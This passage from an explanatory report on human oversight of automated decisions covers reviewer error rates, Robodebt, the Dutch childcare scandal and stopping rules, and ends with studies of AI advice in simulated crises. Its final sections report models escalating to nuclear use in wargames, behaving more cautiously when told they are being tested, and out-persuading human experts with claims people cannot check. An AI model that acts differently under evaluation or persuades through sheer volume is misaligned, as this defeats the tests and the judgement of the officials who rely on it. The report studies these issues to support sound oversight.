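The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's concerns. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it lists twelve assumptions that it considers wrong or too optimistic:

- about the technology: that the system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person;
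- about how people and systems interact: that automation does not influence human judgement, that a supervised decision is not automated, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that reviewers have the means to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects;
- about how people behave: that reviewers know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role.

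The EDPS does not claim these are always false. For instance, it recommends explanations while warning that they can increase overreliance. Its most useful proposal is that the office should presume a decision is automated, and apply effective oversight, when officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This would remove much of the benefit of adding a token reviewer. However, the EDPS presents its advice as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

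### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers check every decision and catch half of the errors, leaving 100. But they also wrongly reverse 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294. After review there are 394 errors, nearly twice as many as before.

If $e$ is the system's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and $r$ the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse, then review reduces the number of errors only if

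$$r < \frac{c\,e}{1-e} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.98} \approx 1\%$$

This is the earlier rule that officials must reject more wrong advice than right advice, with $r$ measuring underreliance and $1-c$ measuring overreliance. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewers could reverse up to 12.5% of its correct decisions before doing more harm than good.

The agreement rate is misleading here too. The reviewers reversed 394 decisions, so they agreed with the system 96% of the time and still made things worse. Perfect reviewers would have agreed 98% of the time. The EDPS describes an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether they followed it too often. Yet Green reports that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as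 a sign that a decision is really automated. Reviewers could pass that test by reversing correct decisions.

An office can often do better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the system refused 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, and 150 of its 200 errors were wrongful refusals. Reviewers who checked only the refusals, with the same skill as before, would catch 75 errors and wrongly reverse about 41 correct decisions, reducing total errors from 200 to about 166. The new errors would all be payments to people who did not qualify, which many people would consider less harmful than leaving a disabled claimant without income. The system's 50 wrongful payments would go unnoticed, so the office would still need to audit a sample of approvals.

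### Five conditions and how to check them

The smaller caseload also gives reviewers more time for each file. An official who reviews 200 files in a seven-hour day has 2.1 minutes for each and would finish all 10,000 in 50 days. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, all 10,000 would take her 357 days, but the 1,500 refusals would take only 54. The office could therefore review every refusal carefully in about the time it takes to glance at every file. To check whether reviewers have enough time, the office should compare how long they spend on a review with how long officials take to decide similar files without the system. It should also check whether reviewers reverse fewer decisions on busy days.

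Reviewers need information that does not come from the system. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an algorithm called the Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to abscond. Lawfare points out that the score took into account how closely the agency was already monitoring that person. Someone under close supervision was therefore more likely to get a high score, which could justify even closer supervision. An officer who saw the high score next to the record of close supervision might mistake the two for separate warnings. An office can check for this by having a second official decide some of the same files from the original documents, without seeing the score or recommendation. If the second official finds many errors that the reviewers missed, the review screen may not be showing reviewers the information they need.

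**Competence** means being able to judge this kind of case and knowing how this system tends to fail. Computer Weekly reports that an Amsterdam appeal court found no meaningful human involvement in Uber's automated dismissals of drivers, partly because the employees did not necessarily have the knowledge to influence the outcome. The EDPS recommends showing trainees real failures, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. Attending a course is weak evidence of competence, so the office should measure each reviewer's $c$ and $r$ on files with known answers, ideally before she reviews live cases.

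A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An office should check whether reversing a decision takes more steps than accepting it. It should also follow a sample of reversals to see whether they took effect or a supervisor cancelled them.

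Even reviewers with formal authority may fear that disagreement will damage their careers, or may put their employer's goals first. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of debt notices discouraged staff from checking them. An office can compare the appraisals and promotions of staff who reverse many decisions with those of equally accurate colleagues who reverse few. It should also ask reviewers anonymously whether they have ever approved a decision they thought was wrong, and why.

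### Unthinking deference in English law

A person who believes that an official simply followed the computer can also challenge the decision in court. In judicial review, an English court examines whether a public body made its decision lawfully, not whether it was the best decision. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identify several existing rules that an official might break by deferring to a system without thinking.

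The closest legal rule is the one against fettering discretion. When the law gives an official a choice, the official must actually make it and cannot treat a policy or someone else's opinion as binding. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. A caseworker who refuses every claim with a high fraud score may similarly be letting a machine decide.

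She may also fail to consider something relevant, such as a letter from the claimant's doctor that the system never processed. She has a duty to take reasonable steps to find out the facts she needs, and she might breach that duty by relying on the score alone. If she uses a score to decide something it was never meant for, she may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account.

When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, the courts had not yet applied these rules to automation bias. Some cases should be fairly simple. If the official ignored the doctor's letter, the claimant can argue that the official left out a relevant fact, and the court need not decide whether the computer was the reason. It is harder to show that a whole office defers too much. Even if every case flagged as high risk ended in refusal, the flags might have been accurate. An official can also lawfully give a score great weight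 if she remains willing to depart from it.

To tell these possibilities apart, a court would need detailed data on how officials decide when they have the system's advice. Kazim and Tomlinson doubt that the government routinely collects or publishes such data, so a claimant may be unable to prove that nobody really considered her case, even if she is right.

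## Monitoring the system after launch

A trial measures how officials use a tool in its first months. Over the following years they may follow it more closely, or start ignoring it after it makes a few bad mistakes, and they get less practice at deciding without it. Managers also cut staff and promise savings on the assumption that the tool works, which makes it harder for them to admit that it doesn't. An office therefore has to decide before launch which results would make it stop using the tool, and keep measuring afterwards.

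### Skills that people stop using

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about lost skills in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator watches a machine that usually works, and has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than average, but the operator has lost the daily practice that maintained it. Classroom training is a poor substitute, because people build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

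The same could happen in a benefits office where software decides the ordinary claims and passes the odd ones to a caseworker. If she no longer sees ordinary claims, she has less to compare the odd ones with. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same question about child welfare screeners hired after the risk score arrived. One remedy in Bainbridge's 1983 paper is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. An office can do something similar by sending each caseworker a few files a week without advice.

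The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could measure how well doctors who were used to it performed without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

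The study cannot prove that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of those high rates were due to luck. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

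Another reason for caution is that, even with the AI switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before it arrived. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection, so lost skill alone would not easily explain this result. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, the effect might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

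Whatever the cause, these figures show why an office should keep its measurements from before launch. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, even though detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the clinic's earlier results.

The form of the advice may also affect how reliance develops. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own experiments, systems that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so an office can't use it to predict the size of the effect. It is still a good reason to repeat tests of caseworkers after six months or a year,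 since a test in the first week would miss a problem that develops through use.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check an AI that rarely fails. A reviewer who finds one error a month has little to show for her effort, and her manager can't easily tell whether she is checking.

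### What to log

The office should record officials' own views before they see the system's advice, at least on a random sample of files. Without this record, nobody can tell whether officials agree with the system more often because it has improved or because they have stopped thinking for themselves. If their first views on similar files become less accurate from year to year, officials may be losing skill or making less effort.

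Monitoring should also track how often each official overrides the system, though rates based on few cases can mislead. If officials override 10% of recommendations on average, one who has handled 50 could easily override from 2% to 18% of them by chance. If managers question her about a single month's rate, she may only learn to agree with the system.

Comparing overrides across groups of applicants can reveal selective adherence. Suppose the system recommends refusing 400 claims from citizens and 400 from migrants, and officials override 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. The officials may be giving citizens the benefit of the doubt, or the system may make more mistakes about citizens. To find out which, the office needs independent decisions on a sample of claims from both groups.

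The system and its caseload can change too. A supplier may update a language model without changing its name, so the office should rerun its paired tests before accepting each new version. Retraining a model on records it helped create can also start a feedback loop like the one that affected policing data.

### Planted errors and blind samples

To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, the office can add files with known errors to their normal work. Suppose that it plants 60 over three months and reviewers catch 36. The catch rate is 60%, and its approximate 95% interval is

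$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{60}} = 0.60 \pm 0.12$$

or about 48% to 72%. If the office had promised that reviewers would catch 80% of errors, it now has good evidence that they don't. If they catch only 30 of the next 60, the rate will have dropped to 50%, but chance could easily produce that change. The office would need four times as many planted errors to halve the width of the interval. It should also spread them across reviewers, because 60 files that all went to the same two people would reveal little about the rest.

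The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. If they found 90 real errors in the same three months, and catch 60% of such errors, there were about 150 in total and they missed 60. With the interval above, the number missed could be from about 34 to 99. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the office should copy them from mistakes it has already found. They should range from a missing payslip to a well-written draft that misstates the law. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* proposes a method with a similar range, measuring how people perform when the AI's help is good, mediocre or poor.

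Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. An office can reduce this risk by planting only a few errors, telling reviewers that some files are tests, and revealing which ones soon afterwards. It must also make sure that no test file leads to a real letter or payment. Planted errors can also motivate reviewers, since managers can reward them for finding these errors when real ones are rare.

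Planted errors measure only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the office should take a random sample of all decisions, including approvals, and have a second official decide each case from the original documents, without seeing the system's advice or the first decision. Officials also disagree when no system is involved, so a third official should settle any differences before the office counts them as errors. If 12 of 400 sampled decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 4.7%. For an office that makes 50,000 decisions a year, that means about 1,500 wrong decisions, but possibly as few as 650 or as many as 2,350.

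A bail court cannot use a second judge to settle who was right, because that judge doesn't know what a detained defendant would have done if released either. The court can use the blind sample to check whether judges still reach their own conclusions, and it can check the forecasts for released defendants against their later court attendance and arrests.

### Why appeals undercount errors

A low number of successful appeals can hide many wrong decisions, though offices often treat it as evidence that their decisions are good. Suppose that 1,000 of those 1,500 wrong decisions were refusals and 500 were payments to people who did not qualify. The people who were wrongly paid will not appeal. If one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and 60% of those appeals succeed, the office will count 60 errors, or 4% of the true number.

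Many people don't appeal a wrong decision because they don't know it is wrong or can't face a dispute with the state. An office can also keep the number of rulings against it low by giving way whenever someone might win. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), an Australian department dropped a woman's debt after she challenged it in court, and so avoided a ruling on whether its whole method was lawful.

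Appeal rulings are still worth reading for their reasons, because a single ruling that a rule is unlawful may apply to every case the rule has affected, however few people appealed. Someone with the authority to act on the rulings therefore has to read them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible agencies identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention.

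### Robodebt

The debt scheme that led to this recommendation used simple income averaging, not machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records equally among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight in which she received benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated her as having under-reported her income, and the agency demanded repayment unless she could show otherwise.

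For example, a student might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then claim benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would receive a demand for A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although she owed nothing.

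Accounts of Robodebt's scale differ because they count different things. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* mentions a settlement of A$1.8 billion. That is close to the illegitimate debt total, so the settlement probably consists mostly of cancelled and refunded debts rather than compensation.

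The first warnings about robodebt came before launch. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that in 2014 an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, objected that nobody had tested it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

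By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process broke the law.

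Suspicion of claimants helps explain why officials dismissed the warnings. In an extract reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission describes an assumption in internal legal advice that a person must have failed to report a change in income if averaging produced a debt. Officials who reason this way will treat every false debt as more evidence of dishonesty. Officials also took silence as confirmation, although some people could not reply because of disability or distress. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner found that welfare fraud was minuscule and that politicians had given the public the opposite impression.

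Responsibility was also split between two departments, one that ran the scheme and one that oversaw the law, so each could assume that the other had dealt with the problem. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* describes their failure to share legal advice as one of the most significant failings.

Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it. The government had approved the scheme as a budget measure, and it might later have to refund every new debt it raised. Stopping would therefore have been more embarrassing in 2017 than in 2015, and more embarrassing still in 2019. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it should not be used as an excuse, especially for an official who intentionally misleads an investigator.

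People who run inquiries also know how events turned out, and in experiments this knowledge made judges overestimate how predictable an outcome had been. In this case, however, officials had put the main warning in writing before the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and demanded it back from those it suspected of fraud. From 2013 it scored applications using a risk model that learned from past cases, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, a practice the authority judged unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked these applications did not learn why the model had given an application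 a high score.

The model selected families, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm. Parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could prove only €1,300 of its required €1,500 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also pursued groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

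The government at first expected to compensate about 26,000 parents and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Both figures leave out children and partners, and the risk model never scored many of these parents, so neither figure measures how many people the model harmed.

In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax administration advised that it had wronged parents in one of these group investigations and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same investigation and also called for compensation. Most of the families received no compensation until after an outside committee reported in late 2019.

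A parliamentary committee examined these failures in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020). After a much-publicised benefit fraud in 2013, politicians had demanded a tougher approach, and officials treated parents who made administrative mistakes as fraudsters. One ministry was responsible for childcare policy and another for paying the allowance, so neither took charge of the problem. The committee also criticised parliament for passing an unforgiving law and the administrative courts for upholding a strict reading of it. The highest of those courts abandoned that reading only in October 2019. Until then, an office that judged its work by its appeal results would have thought it was doing well.

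### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance which result will halt the system, who will halt it and what will happen next. A benefits office might adopt these before launch:

| Measurement | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sample | The whole 95% interval is above the officials' error rate before launch | Officials decide without the system while the office investigates |
| Planted errors | The upper end of the interval is below 75% | Refusals stop until a second official has checked each one |
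| Legal advice and rulings | A tribunal or government lawyer writes that the method is unlawful | No new refusals or debts until an independent lawyer has answered in writing |

Catching 36 of 60 planted errors would trigger the second rule, because the upper end of the interval is 72%. The third rule could have halted Robodebt well before November 2019 if someone outside the two departments had received the advice and the tribunal rulings.

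Following these rules is easier than judging well under pressure because people agree to them before they have much to lose. Before launch, no minister has announced savings from the system, and no official has to admit to harming thousands of people. In the middle of a scandal, the same people can easily find a reason to wait for another review. Under a written rule, the system stops unless somebody signs a decision to keep it running, and that person will have to defend the decision later. This argument rests on psychological research into sunk costs, not on trials of stopping rules in ministries.

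Rules like these will sometimes stop a good system. If a monthly check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. A trigger should therefore pause the system for an investigation, with written conditions for restarting, rather than abolish it automatically. Someone whose budget does not depend on the system should hold the logs and apply the rule, since managers who can edit the measurements can avoid the trigger.

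The office must also be able to work without the system. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to decide claims, or they have not decided one unaided for years, pausing the system will leave families waiting for money. The office should keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims, and practise switching to manual decisions before it has to.

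## Advising on policy and crisis decisions that cannot be scored

A benefits office can measure its errors because it decides thousands of similar claims. A cabinet considering sanctions against a neighbouring country may face such a choice once in a decade. If it imposes sanctions and the neighbour withdraws its troops from a disputed border, nobody can know whether the troops would have left anyway. Ministers who agree on all the facts may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is worth higher fuel prices. Planted errors, blind samples and trials with thousands of cases are therefore of little use for judging advice on such decisions, whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

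### Scoring the forecasts that feed the decision

The cabinet can still score parts of the decision. "Will sanctions work?" is too vague, but "Will the troops leave by 31 March?" has a clear answer. An adviser gives the event a probability $p$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecast of 0.8 that the troops will leave scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if they leave and $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ if they stay. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

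A single score is weak evidence, because a good forecaster who says 80% should still be wrong one time in five. If an adviser gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight happen, her average score is 0.16. If only six happen, it is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% throughout. Her score is worse in the second case because she was overconfident, meaning more certain than her record justifies.

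The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple formulas that extrapolated from past trends did better than the experts. About 15% of the events experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

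Some people forecast much better than this. Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments and called roughly the top 2% of participants "superforecasters". *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The gap had been shrinking, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The newest models may therefore already match the best people, but a projection can't establish that. Many of the test questions also concern data series such as share prices, unlike most questions a cabinet faces. A ministry could put fifty of its own questions to its analysts and to a model, and compare their scores a year later.

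Even then, it could not fully score the forecast that matters most, which is how much difference sanctions would make. To estimate that, an adviser needs one probability with sanctions and another without, and only the one that matches the cabinet's decision can be scored. A bail court likewise cannot observe what the people it detains would have done if released.

### Groupthink and the doubts about it

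Ministers usually decide in a group, which can hide the doubts of its members. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close group want to agree so much that they stop examining the alternatives. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. President Kennedy's advisers supported a plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles within days. Some advisers had doubts about the plan but said little about them in meetings.

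Janis chose failures and then looked for groupthink in them, so hindsight may have shaped what he found. Aldag and Fuller argued in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that research gave little support to his full theory. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Kramer used records that Janis had not seen and concluded that Kennedy's concern about political damage at home explained more of the Bay of Pigs decision than the group's wish for harmony did. If Kramer is right, better discussion might not have stopped the invasion. People do keep quiet in meetings, but a ministry should not assume that this explains every bad decision, or that an AI adviser would fix it.

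### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers test AI advice in simulated crises because they can't wait for real ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in some way, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

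*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams on a simulated confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These results describe models that developers have long since replaced, but none of the 2026 experiments below compares models with experts.

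*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. In each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

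Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them in less than 2%.

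This difference arises partly because Payne counted games rather than answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and at that length a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as the different models, a rival that also escalates, or rules under which somebody wins.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a ministry is that models often answer the same crisis question inconsistently. All five answers to an identical question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asks once could therefore get advice that the next run would contradict. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%).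 Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Comparisons with people are harder to interpret. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same four crisis exercises that groups of American MBA students had completed. Depending on the model, the models' choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time. But students aren't experts, and a model that disagrees with them may be giving better advice.

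### How much depends on the set-up

Some of these games reward drastic action. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two imaginary countries has nuclear weapons. If the model launches in the tenth round, after nine scripted rounds of escalation, it destroys its rival and wins, with no possibility of retaliation. A launch under those rules is poor evidence of what the model would advise a real government.

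Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, points out that these replacements caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. In both cases, though, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

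The instructions given to a model also affect how much it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, using a small model. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But prompts can also increase escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a government that always gave in would score very well on escalation.

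These objections mostly concern how often models escalate, which depends on the game. They matter less when researchers keep the game the same and change one detail that should be irrelevant, because the game then can't explain a difference in the results. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in the game with scripted rounds recommended a nuclear strike far less often under the same rules when they had to reason in Japanese rather than English.

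Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested another such detail on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war. The prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, in all 32 combinations. Half of the runs also included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for every model.

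The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths.

A ministry's own safety test could therefore make a model look more cautious than it will be in use. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually direct, but models may not need such a hint. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

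Chupilkin's method is also useful in itself, because it doesn't require a known right answer. A ministry could choose five facts that matter to its decision and run each of the 32 combinations ten times with the sentence about testing and ten times without it, for a total of 640 calls. The ministry would learn which facts drive the model's advice, and ministers could decide whether they want advice that gives those facts that much weight.

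### When the adviser is persuasive

A language model may be very good at convincing ministers even if nobody can show that its advice is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint they have since extended. Members of the British public rated a policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again.

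The AI's strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

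The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a claim was false.

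Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a cabinet that votes on the afternoon of the briefing would decide before the influence had time to fade.

Ministers know more than most of the public and have staff who can argue back, but the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only 1.6 points smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues studied resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they could check it against a picture of the aircraft. A minister cannot check a forecast of a rival's intentions that way.

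A minister who finds an AI's case convincing has learned little about whether it is right. If a ministry chose between AI systems by asking ministers which briefings were most helpful, it might select the most persuasive system. If that system is also sycophantic, it may reinforce whatever view the minister already held. A word limit on briefings would help, provided it keeps them short enough for staff to check every factual claim before the meeting.

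### Procedures for a one-off decision

A ministry can't show that a procedure improved one particular decision, but it can choose procedures that have worked elsewhere.

**Separating forecasts from values** makes it clear what ministers disagree about. Suppose advisers think the neighbour's troops have a 35% chance of leaving with sanctions and a 20% chance without them. If $V$ is the value of a withdrawal and $C$ the cost of sanctions, then sanctions are worthwhile when

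$$(0.35 - 0.20)\,V > C$$

or when a withdrawal is worth more than about 6.7 times the cost. If an AI system puts the chance with sanctions at only 25%, the withdrawal has to be worth 20 times the cost. A minister who values it at ten times the cost needs to settle the disagreement about the forecast, while one who values it at thirty times can support sanctions either way.

Officials used a version of this procedure in the 1970s, when Denver was divided over which bullets its police should carry. *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (Hammond and Adelman, 1976) describes how ballistics experts rated the bullets on properties such as stopping power and danger to bystanders, while officials and residents said how much each property should count. The city council accepted the bullet that scored best when these judgments were combined. This was one case with no comparison group. Using an AI system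 for the forecasts is still only a proposal.

**Collecting independent judgements before discussion** prevents the first speaker from anchoring everyone else. In the Delphi method, experts write their estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) found that such groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many participants were students, so this is limited evidence about ministers. Discussion can still help afterwards, since it appeared to reduce some errors among the development officials described earlier. If the cabinet uses an AI system, ministers should write down their own estimates before they see its answer.

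**Asking several differently built models** helps only if they make different mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd on 31 questions, but the study did not test advice to officials. A ministry seeking policy advice can at least see where models disagree. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models on crisis scenarios, and 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers. On whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, and nearly every answer was no. The models may agree because the answer is sound or because they learned from similar text, so their agreement should not count as eight independent opinions.

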